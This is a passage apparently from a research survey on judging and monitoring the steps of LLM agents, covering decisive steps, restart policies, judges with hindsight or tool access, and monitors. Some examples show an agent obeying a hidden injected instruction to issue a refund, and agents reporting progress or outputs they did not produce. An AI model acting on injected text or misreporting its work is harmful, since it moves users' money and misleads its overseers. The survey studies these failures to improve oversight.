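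Of the 47 failures, 17 were sudden in this sense and 30 were gradual. The weaker agent had 20 sudden failures and 40 gradual ones. In one gradual failure, an agent working on the algebra library SymPy suspected early on that a simplification routine was producing invalid numbers. Six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded, but the chance of success then fell over more than 20 steps as the agent pursued the idea. The GPT-6 judges marked the step where the agent formed the idea. The other judges marked the edit that put it into practice, six steps after the point of no return. Most of the decline happened between those two steps, so neither choice captures it.

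In the simulated repeats, the full procedure found the exact decisive step 39% of the time in sudden failures and 22% of the time in gradual ones. Much of the apparent disagreement about a "first mistake" may therefore come from asking for one step when the agent lost the task over many. The point of no return is easier to use in gradual failures because it marks when almost all the chance of success has gone, regardless of how many steps that took.

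### Restarting at the measured points

If an agent is on a losing path, starting again may be better than continuing. But waiting to be sure leaves fewer steps for the new attempt. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which starting again, with only the remaining steps, has a probability of success at least 0.10 higher than continuing.

They calculated what would happen under different rules, using the 47 measured runs and the agent's original attempts:

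| Where the agent restarts | Success on runs that had failed | Success on an average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Decisive step | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5's label | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

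In the last column, the measured points raised the result from 0.44 to 0.57, while every judge's labels lowered it. But in the middle column, which covers runs that were going to fail, restarting at the newest judges' labels worked slightly better than restarting at the measured points, and always restarting at step 10 worked best.

The difference comes from the successful runs. The judges' labels would interrupt many of them, at a rate Shen and colleagues estimated from the ten they included. For the measured points, they had curves only for failed runs and assumed that no successful run would be interrupted. A real controller wouldn't know in advance which runs would succeed, so 0.57 is optimistic, though the judges' false alarms are still a serious problem.

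Shen and colleagues then made 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs that had a restart point. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of the runs, however, the restart point was before the first step, so restarting was just another attempt at the task. Those attempts succeeded 26% of the time, about the same as the estimated 27% for continuing. In the other 17 runs, where the agent did abandon some work, restarting succeeded 49% of the time, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing, so the overall average understates the benefit in these cases.

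The findings come from one kind of task and two models of the same family, and the step limit also affects the results. Shen and colleagues gave continuations the full 100 steps in ten of the runs. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six of those runs and moved later in the other four. Some late losses therefore had more to do with running out of steps than with a bad decision.

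### Steps that are wrong but cost nothing

People who label mistakes can fairly reply that a step can be wrong without lowering the chance of success, either because the agent was going to fail anyway or because it can easily repair the damage.

Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, provide clear examples from a task where the harm is not a matter of opinion. Agents had up to ten commands to repair a small simulated computer network with one or two faults. Each broken part needed one repair, so the number of broken parts gave the distance *d* from a working network. A program tracked that number after every command and gave each action the score

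*d*(before) − *d*(after) − 1.

A repair scores 0, a command that changes nothing scores −1, and one that breaks a working part scores −2 or less. The score doesn't depend on what the agent is likely to do next.

For one mid-ranked agent, Labarta and colleagues also estimated *V* before and after 102 actions that had changed the number of broken parts, using four continuations from each point. Before the action, all four continuations failed in 85 cases, all four succeeded in 16, and the results were mixed in one. The estimate of *V* did not change after any of the 19 harmful actions, or after 56 of the 83 actions that repaired something.

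Four continuations are too few to show that an outcome was certain. An agent with a 20% chance of success would fail all four 41% of the time. Some of these outcomes may have been less certain than they looked, but a judge trained on such estimates would still wrongly learn that breaking a working network connection does no harm. The edit in the sales-report run did harm too. It left *V* unchanged, but it altered time-zone code that had been working, so someone now has two faults to repair.

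The reply supports treating the labels as records of mistakes, but it doesn't make them a good guide to where an agent lost its task or when it should restart. It also limits what Shen and colleagues' results can prove, because a fall in *V* measures a step against the agent's usual behaviour rather than the correct action. Many of the labelled steps where *V* didn't fall may have been habitual mistakes, like the false assumption that an agent makes 95% of the time. Checking this would require replacing those steps with the correct action and running the agent again.

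Labarta and colleagues also tested whether they could predict harm before a command ran. Their best predictor used the activity inside the agent's model as it wrote the command. Given one moment when the network was about to get worse within three commands and one when it wasn't, the predictor rated the first as riskier about 77% of the time. A predictor that used only the command, the visible state of the network and the model's confidence did so 73% of the time. Harm therefore seems partly predictable in advance, though most of the predictive information was available without looking inside the model.

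### Testing a suspected step by intervention

Someone who suspects a particular step can test it without measuring the whole run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that restores the situation before the step, lets the agent choose again, and runs it to the end many times. The tool can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history or swap in another model.

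Shah's example is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Letting the agent choose again at the decision changes the outcome, even though the tool call looks like the step at fault because it moves the money. Letting it choose again at the call changes nothing, because it has already decided on the refund by then.

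Such tests need careful interpretation because, after a step is redrawn, the agent also makes every later choice again. The resulting success rate therefore equals *V* just before the redrawn step. In the sales-report run, that rate is 0.50 for reading the test file, 0.70 for the diagnosis, and 0.10 each for the edit and the test.

Reading the test file appears to have a large effect only because the agent then gets another chance at the diagnosis. Shah's solution is to blame the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which he calls the point of commitment. With 20 reruns per step and two successes each at the edit and the test, the rule would blame the diagnosis. With 50 reruns and five successes each, the smaller effects would also be distinguishable from zero, and the rule would blame the test. The rule identifies the last chance to save the run, which may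 not be the step that did the most damage.

Forcing the correct action tests more directly whether an error was decisive. In the sales-report run, forcing the right diagnosis raises the success rate to 0.90, compared with 0.70 when the agent chooses again. The correction therefore adds 0.20 to the success rate of a second try.

Some failures need two mistakes, and testing one step at a time then counts the same blame twice. Shah handles this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. The failure rate is 1 with both original mistakes in place, 0.30 with one of them, and 0.09 with neither. Each mistake's share is its average effect, taken over whether the other is in place:

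½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

The two shares add up to 0.91, the whole increase in the failure rate. In a simulation with that total, Shah's tool estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and close to zero for a third, irrelevant step.

Shah has so far checked the tool's accuracy only on small artificial systems like this one, where the right answer is known. The demonstrations use simulated tools that return the same results every time.

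## Whether seeing more of the run and the plan corrects the judge

A judge that blames the wrong step may have reasoned badly, or it may have lacked a fact that would have settled the question. In the sales-report run, the judge might not have seen the later test failures, the line of code with the date filter, the agent's plan for after the edit, or its reason for suspecting the time zone. A developer can give a judge the code, the plan and the agent's reasons during the run, but can add the later steps only after the agent has taken them.

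### The same actions, with and without the rest of the run

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used six models to test what seeing the later steps adds. Three were decision models, which answer a question with a choice or a score instead of text, and three were ordinary language models set up to answer the same questions. The paper gives the most detail for JEV, a decision model from TypeSafe AI.

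Most of the tests used ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, where some tasks have a fixed order. For example, an agent that must put a heated mug on a table has to heat it first. When the six models chose the actions themselves, they tended to skip ahead to later steps. Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination with an object it still had to clean, heat or cool. JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to the step that had to come first. When the goal no longer mentioned the destination, JEV gave the required step 77.6%. JEV could therefore identify the required step, but it favored the easier one when the goal mentioned the destination.

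The same models then judged actions in recorded runs. They saw either the prefix, which ended with the action and left out its result, or the whole run. They also answered one of two questions:

- **Value:** how likely is the agent to finish the task in its remaining steps if it takes this action and then carries on as usual?
- **Progress:** did the action make a useful contribution toward the goal?

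The Progress question came with a reminder that useful progress still counts if the run later fails, and that an unnecessary detour doesn't become useful if the run later succeeds. The judges saw the goal, the observations and the actions, but not the agent's reasoning, any plan, or a label for whether the run had succeeded.

Liu and colleagues restarted agents from the 116 situations and asked the Progress question about the first action of each successful run. JEV's average score was 0.41 with only the prefix and 0.59 with the whole run, and the other five models' scores also rose. Since all these runs succeeded, outcome bias could account for part of the rise.

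### The heated mug

In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug in cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV gave these Progress scores:

| Step | Action | Prefix | Prefix and the action's result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks around | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 2 | Looks around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Goes to the coffee machine | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
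| 4 | Takes the mug | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Goes to the cabinet | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 6 | Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Takes the mug out | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10 | Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 11 | Goes to the cabinet | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 12 | Puts the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

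When JEV judged from the prefix, it scored putting the cold mug away at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20, the same mistake it tended to make as an actor. Seeing each action's immediate result made this slightly worse (0.90 and 0.18), perhaps because the result confirmed that the mug was now in the cabinet. Once JEV could see the heating later in the run, its score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66. With the whole run visible, it scored opening the microwave higher (0.76) than putting the cold mug away (0.60).

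The correction is incomplete, though. The agent gained nothing by putting the cold mug away, since it took the mug straight out again. The judge still scored that step higher than two necessary steps, going to the microwave (0.50) and going to the coffee machine to fetch the mug (0.44). A judge that followed the reminder about detours would have ranked putting the cold mug away near the bottom.

The second look around scored about the same in every column. The agent had just received the same description of the room, so a judge could recognise the repetition without any later steps.

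Liu and colleagues also ranked the actions within each run by score, covering 2,849 actions in 167 runs. Compared with the ranking from the prefix, an action moved by an average of 1.95 places when JEV also saw its result, and by 3.30 places when it saw the whole run. The runs averaged 17 actions, so these moves are sizeable. However, they only measure how much JEV's assessment changed, and some of the changes may have been for the worse.

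### Why the success question fails in hindsight

The choice of question mattered as much as the later steps. Liu and colleagues took 462 runs that each contained at least one milestone, an action that achieved a subgoal, and at least one empty action, which changed nothing and repeated earlier behaviour or failed as a command. With the whole run visible, JEV's average scores were:

| Type of action | Value question | Progress question |
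|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 0.632 | 0.659 |
| Other | 0.604 | 0.440 |
| Empty | 0.577 | 0.298 |

Within a run, milestones scored 0.36 higher than empty actions on the Progress question but only 0.05 higher on the Value question. The Value gap is small because a judge who has read the ending already knows the outcome. Given the full record, the probability of success is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, whichever action the question is about.

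Strictly read, the Value question is about a different quantity, the chance of success if this agent carries on from that point (*Q*). This does vary along a finished run. In the sales-report run, it was 0.70 after the agent read the test file and 0.10 after the diagnosis. But to give those answers, a judge has to ignore the ending it has just read, and JEV's flat scores suggest that it didn't. Even a judge that ignored the ending would have trouble telling useful actions from empty ones, because an empty action leaves *Q* unchanged. For example, if the agent looks around a second time just after heating the mug, its chance of success is still high. The Progress question is closer to the advantage, which measures the change in the chance of success.

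Even with the better question and the whole run, the judges made many mistakes. For a run with *R* milestones, Liu and colleagues counted how many received one of the judge's *R* highest scores. The decision model Decider v1.2 missed 36.5% of them, and GPT-6 Luna, an ordinary language model, missed 54.1%. The test was also fairly easy, since it compared actions that completed a subgoal with actions that had no effect. It doesn't show whether hindsight helps a judge separate a sensible search that found nothing from aimless searching.

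In Mohammadi's support-desk test, the judge's instructions mattered mainly for the less obvious faults. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply flagged all 100 runs in which the agent had skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount. It flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order twice and never read the refund policy. Telling a judge to check every step didn't help if it saw only the reply.

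### Training an agent on each kind of score

Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter agent. Each action's credit was

(GRPO credit) + 0.5 × (JEV's score − average score for the group of runs).

A separate agent was trained for each combination of view and question. The third column covers the 68 ALFWorld tasks in which the agent must clean, heat or cool something before putting it down.

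| Scores used in training | ALFWorld, all tasks (%) | ALFWorld, ordered tasks (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 72.8 | not reported | 56.8 |
| Prefix, Value | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.7 |
| Prefix, Progress | 78.3 | 79.9 | 66.6 |
| Whole run, Value | 69.3 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
| Whole run, Progress | 82.9 | 86.8 | 71.4 |

The combination that judged best also trained the best agent, and its lead was largest on the ordered tasks, where later steps should matter most. JEV completed only 14.7% of those tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a model can give useful credit for steps it would not have taken. The scores cost only $22 to $30 per training run.

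The size of the benefit is less certain. ALFWorld had 140 test tasks, so the lead over the next-best combination is five or six tasks, and each figure averages three evaluations rather than three training runs. The GRPO figures come from Feng and colleagues' earlier paper. If Value scores from the whole run mostly repeat the outcome, adding them to GRPO should change little, yet on WebShop the agent trained with them scored 11.5 points above GRPO. This suggests that the two set-ups differed in other ways, so the comparison among the four combinations is more reliable than the comparison with GRPO. GiGPO, which needs no judge, scored higher on ALFWorld in its own paper with a model of the same size.

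Both environments are text-only, and no run lasted longer than 30 actions. It is unclear whether a judge can still connect an early step to its consequences in a software repair of several hundred steps. Liu and colleagues recommend such models for scoring finished runs and consider them less suitable for filtering an agent's actions as it works, when only the first part of the run exists.

### Letting the judge inspect the environment

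A judge can inspect the environment before the run ends, if the developer allows it. In an example from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent had to turn on a computer's Do Not Disturb setting. The judge found nothing conclusive in the agent's screenshots. It then looked at the live desktop, saw a notification still showing, and ran several commands to check whether the setting was on. It also opened the wrong menu and had to close it, so it is safer to let a judge work on a copy of the environment.

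In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such access helps. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office programs. The same model judged each run twice, once from the record alone and once with tools. For the file, database and office tasks, a program first repeated the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge could examine. For web research, the judge could search and open pages itself. The table gives F1 scores.

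| Type of task | Runs | GPT-5-mini, record only | GPT-5-mini, with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, record only | DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 27 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 156 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 100 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Slides | 42 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
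| Text documents | 24 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 516 | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools helped both models on every type of task, by about 13 points on average. That average weights each type equally, although there were 42 slide runs and 129 file runs. Weighting by number of runs would lower GPT-5-mini's gain to about 9.5 points and leave DeepSeek's at nearly 14.

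A stronger model can make up for some of the missing access. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the record alone, while GPT-5-mini with tools scored 72.4 at its low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Extra reasoning helped less reliably, since GPT-5-mini's score fell from medium to high. Giving DeepSeek more turns to investigate did raise its scores, mostly in the first few extra turns.

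These verdicts concern finished runs or single items in a search answer, rather than steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about steps, from agents that analyse data by writing code. Existing step judges missed silent errors, where the code runs without an error message but does the wrong thing. In one case, the agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around some proposed roads and saved the map. The judge accepted this, although the saved map did not show the zone. Judges also treated harmless mistakes as fatal, such as guessing a column name, getting an error message and then looking up the real name.

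Qiu and colleagues' judge, DataPRM, can run code on the data and query images before it scores a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for an error that can't be recovered from, and 0.5 for one the agent can correct. To test what each part added, they had different versions of the judge choose among 4 or 16 attempts at each question:

| Version of the judge | Correct with 4 attempts (%) | Correct with 16 attempts (%) |
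|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 33.8 | 38.9 |
| Writes code, no access to the environment | 34.0 | 38.9 |
| Writes code, with access | 36.7 | 39.8 |
| With access and the 0.5 score | 37.1 | 40.9 |

Writing code barely helped the judge until it could run the code in the agent's environment, and even then the gains were small. The percentages fit a set of 450 questions, so this access added 12 correct answers with 4 attempts but only 4 correct answers with 16 attempts. Checking a step this way also took three times as many tokens as GenPRM, a judge that only reads the record.

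More material helps only if the judge can use it. *EVIDENT* (2026) compares two ways of showing the same judge the same runs by agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the judge received the raw screenshots, it agreed with human labels 58% to 72% of the time. When a model first extracted the relevant evidence from the screenshots, agreement was 89% to 97%. However, the extracting model may record something wrongly, and the judge then has no way to notice.

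### A reviewer without the coordinator's plan

In a team of agents, a coordinator often splits up the work and a reviewer checks each worker's part. Suppose the online shop decides to store all its times in UTC, the international standard. The coordinator has one worker change the program that exports the orders and another change the sales report that reads them. A reviewer who sees only the report's new code may well reject it because it misreads every file the shop currently has, although it will be correct once the other worker finishes. If the coordinator hadn't planned to change the export program too, the same code would be a serious bug.

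If 60% of such changes belong to a larger plan, a reviewer that can't see the plan does best by approving them all, and it will be wrong 40% of the time. One sentence from the coordinator saying whether the change is part of the plan would remove the uncertainty. *Global Coherence* (2026) makes the general point that no amount of reasoning can guarantee the right action if the fact that decides the case is missing from the context.

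In the opposite failure, every part passes its own review but the whole is still wrong. For example, the export might correctly write times in UTC and the report might correctly read them, while the date filter still ends the day at local midnight. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that guards against this with a final check, comparing the finished product with the original request and the answers to all the subtasks.

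Developers have found several ways to give reviewers the part of the plan they need. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the planner writes tests for each subtask in advance, and a worker's output must pass all of them. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), the reviewer starts with no memory of the work but has to address every condition set for the subtask and cite evidence for each. Under the instructions in *Adversarial Review* (2026), every new reviewer gets more context: the project's documents, the related code and any earlier reviews.

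Other developers withhold context because a reviewer who has followed the work may come to share its assumptions. In the writing tool *CoWriter* (2026), the reviewer gets the document and the author's goal, but not the conversation that produced the document. In the research system *ArcticSwarm* (2026), some reviewers have worked on the question and bring their own searches and candidate answers, while at least one has done no research and so starts without a preferred answer.

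Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, comes closest to testing which approach is better. He planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work, a mixture of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them with different amounts of context:

| What the reviewer had | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| The work only | 28.6 |
| The work and the full conversation that produced it | 27.1 |
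| The work and the original request | 23.8 |
| The work, the full conversation and an earlier review | 21.7 |

Knowing the request didn't help the reviewer, but the difference between 28.6% and 23.8% falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The reviewer that saw only the work came first in one of three repetitions. Song discarded one set of results because he could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output, and the records for the rest are unverified.

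More importantly, a reader could find most of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, in the work itself, so seeing the request could add little. One type of error did depend on the intended setting. The reviewer with the full conversation found 18% of these errors, compared with 13% for the reviewer with only the work. Song didn't test that difference for significance. It fits the idea that context helps mainly when the work alone doesn't reveal the error, but the evidence is weak.

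No published experiment seems to have given a reviewer the same worker output with and without the coordinator's plan and compared the verdicts. Such a test would need some outputs that look wrong but fit the plan, and others that look right but don't fit it.

Smaller pieces of context have mixed effects. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), judges decided whether an agent had held back from a task it shouldn't carry out. Telling the judge the task's category changed about 3 of 200 verdicts, though it made the written explanations more precise. A checklist of subgoals had a larger effect in Kim and colleagues' web tests. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered the weaker agent's success rate when the judge had no checklist, but not when it had one. This is direct evidence about judging steps, but the checklist came from the user's request, not from an agent's plan.

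A wrong plan can also mislead a reviewer. In the sales-report run, a reviewer who sees the instruction "correct the time zone" will approve the edit more confidently than one who doesn't. The plan therefore needs its own review. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), a judge rates the plan using only the goal, the available tools and the plan itself, so that later events can't affect the rating. In a separate call, it scores whether the agent followed the plan. The instructions in *Adversarial Review* likewise forbid a worker to write code until the reviewers have agreed on the plan.

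### The agent's own reasons

Agents usually write a sentence or two before each action, which often reve
 the plan. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests whether these sentences help a judge decide if a web agent has completed its task. When judges saw only the screenshots and actions, most recognised fewer of the successful runs. The largest drop was about 13 percentage points, for OpenAI's o4-mini. Judges probably missed more successes because a click is hard to interpret without knowing its purpose.

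Reasons can mislead as well, since judges often believe an agent that describes progress it hasn't made, even when the screenshots contradict it.

Both findings concern verdicts on whole runs. No comparable test seems to exist for single steps, and Liu and colleagues left the agent's reasoning out of all their judging experiments. When an agent opens a twelfth source file, its stated reason could be the only sign of which possibility it was trying to rule out. With the time-zone edit, the judge would learn from the stated reason what the edit was for, but would also read a convincing statement of the false diagnosis. The judge would still have to open the code and read the date filter to find the error.

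## Whether an unreliable step verdict is still worth acting on

A judge given the code, the plan and the agent's reasons will still misjudge many steps. Its verdicts may still be useful, depending on how a developer uses them. A false alarm can lose the developer a success if it makes them throw away a good run, but it may do no harm if it only moves a finished run down a ranking.

### When restarting pays

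Suppose a developer restarts every run in which the judge reports a mistake. Four quantities determine whether this helps:

- *s*: the share of runs that would succeed if left alone.
- *r*: the share of failing runs that the judge flags.
- *q*: the share of succeeding runs that it flags.
- *R*: the success rate of a restart (not, as before, the outcome of a single run).

Restarting turns a share *R* of the flagged failing runs into successes, which adds (1 − *s*)*rR*. It also loses the flagged good runs that fail the second time, which subtracts *sq*(1 − *R*). So

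gain = (1 − *s*)*rR* − *sq*(1 − *R*).

This is positive when

*R* > *sq* / [(1 − *s*)*r* + *sq*].

The right-hand side is the share of flagged runs that would have succeeded anyway. Restarting is therefore worthwhile if flagged runs succeed more often after a restart than they would if left alone.

In Shen and colleagues' software-repair study, an average attempt succeeded 44% of the time. The GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in almost every failed run, but also in eight of the ten successful ones. With *s* = 0.44, *r* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, restarting raises overall success only if *R* exceeds about 0.39. Restarts at GPT-6.1 Sol's labels rescued 32% of the failed runs, which is below that threshold, and they lowered overall success, as expected.

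If the judge had flagged only 10% of the successful runs, the threshold for *R* would have been about 0.07. With *R* = 0.32, restarting would then have added 15 percentage points to the success rate, even if the judge still marked the wrong step in nearly every failed run. If the judge had also missed half the failed runs, restarting would still have added 6 points. In this case, whether restarting helps depends on how often the judge flags successful runs.

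### Restarting with the old edits

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built a restart system around a small monitor, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on whether each run eventually succeeded and on how many of the originally failing tests the agent's code passed along the way. The developer limits how many successful runs the monitor may stop, and the monitor catches as many failures as it can within that limit.

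After an alarm, the agent restarts without its earlier conversation. Its abandoned edits are not applied by default, but it receives them as an unverified lead and can inspect them and apply them if they look useful. Wang and colleagues avoided a written summary of the first attempt because summaries tended to make the agent repeat the same faulty reasoning.

They tested this on 100 software faults with five runs each. With the limit set at 25%, the monitor flagged 68% of the failing runs and 24% of the successful ones. For a 27-billion-parameter agent that normally succeeded 66.6% of the time, the published rates work out as follows per 1,000 runs:

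| | Restart from scratch | Restart with the old edits |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued, of 228 flagged | 46 | 66 |
| Successful runs lost, of 160 flagged | 44 | 14 |
| Net gain | 2 | 52 |
| Overall success rate | 66.8% | 71.8% |

Both columns use the same monitor and alarms. Most of the difference comes from the good runs, which the agent could usually still finish because it kept its edits. The system helps by letting the agent complete an edit before stopping the run. When Wang and colleagues stopped runs immediately, the agent lost 18.8% of falsely flagged runs, up from 8.8%.

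Restarts from scratch succeeded about 42% of the time, well below the agent's usual 66.6%, because the flagged runs were mostly on hard tasks. A developer who put 66.6% into the formula would have expected a gain of 10 points instead of 0.2. The tiny gain also suggests that the monitor was better at recognising hard tasks than bad attempts, since a fresh attempt at a hard task is no more likely to succeed than the first one was at its start.

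Restarting with the old edits used 44% more tokens than a single attempt, and restarting from scratch used 18% more. Both used fewer tokens than running every task twice would.

### Stopping a run to save money

A developer may also stop flagged runs without restarting them. *R* is then zero, so the number of successes can only fall, and the aim is to spend less on each one. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, show that this works only if

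*g* > *m* + *q*,

where *g* is the share of running costs that stopping avoids and *m* is the cost of monitoring as a share of the same running costs.

A good judge can still fail this test if its checks cost too much. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 was the best judge at ranking failing runs above successful ones. It avoided 16% of the running costs, but its checks added 45%, so each success cost about a third more.

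Liang and colleagues trained a group of 7-billion-parameter models to do the monitoring instead. On 425 runs that cost $28.44 in total, these models' checks cost $0.44, compared with $33.20 for checks by GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost per success fell by 4.5%, but this saving depends on very few runs, because the monitor stopped only six of the 119 failing runs and three of the 306 successful ones.

A false-alarm rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another. Liang and colleagues set the alarm threshold to stop 5% of successful runs. On the harder tasks of SWE-bench Pro, it stopped 40 of 144 successful runs, or 28%. Longer runs may be part of the reason, since each additional check can raise a false alarm. The cost per success still fell by 24%, which might suit a developer with many interchangeable tasks, but not one who needs every task done.

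### Interrupting the agent

Instead of abandoning a run, a system can undo the latest action or warn the agent and let it continue. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The Intervention Paradox*. Given one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, their judge rated the step from the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time.

Acting on the step verdicts was often harmful. On HotpotQA's research questions, the MiniMax-M2.1 agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38% when the system undid flagged actions, while GLM-4.7's stayed at about 70%. Nearly all the damage on these questions came from interruptions at the first or second step, when the agent was about to succeed. A single reversal could make the agent abandon a correct answer and start searching unnecessarily.

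Vasudev and colleagues use the same trade-off as the restart formula, but measure its two sides directly:

gain = (share that fail) × (share of failures rescued) − (share that succeed) × (share of successes spoiled).

In a pilot on ALFWorld's household tasks, an agent succeeded 10.7% of the time. Interrupting it turned 12% of its failures into successes and 56% of its successes into failures. Because failures were much more common, the net effect was still a gain of 4.7 percentage points (0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56). On the full set of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

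They recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks before using such a system. This is sensible, but an agent that succeeds on one task in nine will complete only five or six of the 50, so the developer would have to repeat the pilot several times to estimate the share of successes the system spoils.

Better prediction would not have helped much on HotpotQA. If the system had undone actions only in runs that were going to fail, the success rate would have risen by 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent. Always choosing the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11 points.

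### Choosing among finished runs

Choosing between two finished runs requires much less of a judge. Suppose an agent attempts the same task twice, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. The developer keeps the run that the judge did not flag, or picks at random if the judge flagged both or neither. The choice matters only when one run succeeds and the other fails, which happens with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). The judge then leads to the right choice with probability ½(1 + *r* − *q*). Compared with a single attempt, this gives

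gain = *s*(1 − *s*)(*r* − *q*).

Any judge that flags failing runs more often than successful ones on the same task will help. With *s* = 0.44, *r* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the gain is 5 points, even though the judge flags four out of five successful runs. The restart formula gives the same result if *R* = *s*, meaning that a restarted run is as likely to succeed as a full new attempt. Shen and colleagues' restarts were less likely to succeed because they had only the steps left over from the first attempt.

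*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that selection works with a judge trained on human step labels. The study used 2,518 runs from software repair, command-line work and bioinformatics, in which annotators had marked the first mistake. Its definition of a mistake was almost the same as the one Shen and colleagues gave their judges.

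Traverse is a benchmark built from 1,423 of these runs. The best of six large models found the exact first mistake in 27% of the flawed software runs and 32% of the flawed command-line runs. Among the software runs, GPT-5.5 reported a mistake in 82% of those that had one, but also in about 55% of those that had none. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 32% and 17%.

Even a judge that reproduced these labels perfectly would be a mediocre guide to when to restart a run. In the full collection, 343 runs succeeded despite a labelled mistake and 588 failed without one, so the judge would flag about 57% of the failing runs and 30% of the successful ones. Restarting the flagged runs would increase the number of successes only if more than 31% of the restarts succeeded.

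Rahman and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge called Scout on 1,904 labelled runs. They trained it first on written explanations of the human labels, and then with rewards for verdicts that matched the labels. About 91% of the steps were correct, so a judge could score well on a simple measure by approving everything. To prevent this, the reward for a flawed run multiplies the share of correct steps that Scout approves by the share of incorrect steps that it catches. Approving everything makes the second share zero, and therefore the product zero.

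To choose among finished runs, Scout gives each one a probability of being correct, and the developer keeps the run with the highest. The table gives success rates in percent:

| How the run was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash as judge | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| Scout as judge | 90.2 | 78.0 |

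Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, and Scout leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about five of them. On SWE-bench, a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.8%, only about six of 500 tasks behind Scout. Scout also raised success on bioinformatics tasks from 50.1% to 53.2%, although it had never trained on that field.

These results show that training on step labels can produce a useful judge of whole runs. Because the selection uses only Scout's overall probability, the results don't show that finding the right step matters for choosing a run.

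### Progress Advantage: scores from the agent's own training

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get step scores without training a judge at all. Reinforcement learning often starts from a reference model, π_ref, and penalises the agent for moving too far from it, with a strength β. At each point, the best policy under this penalty, π*, multiplies the reference probability of an action by exp((*Q** − *V**)/β). Rearranging gives a score that they call Progress Advantage:

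β · log(π*(*a* | *h*) / π_ref(*a* | *h*)) = *Q**(*h*, *a*) − *V**(*h*).

An action gets a positive score if training made it more likely and a negative score if training made it less likely. Suppose training lowered the probability of the time-zone diagnosis from 0.50 to 0.25 and raised that of the correct diagnosis from 0.50 to 0.75. With β = 1, the time-zone diagnosis would score −0.69 and the correct one +0.41.

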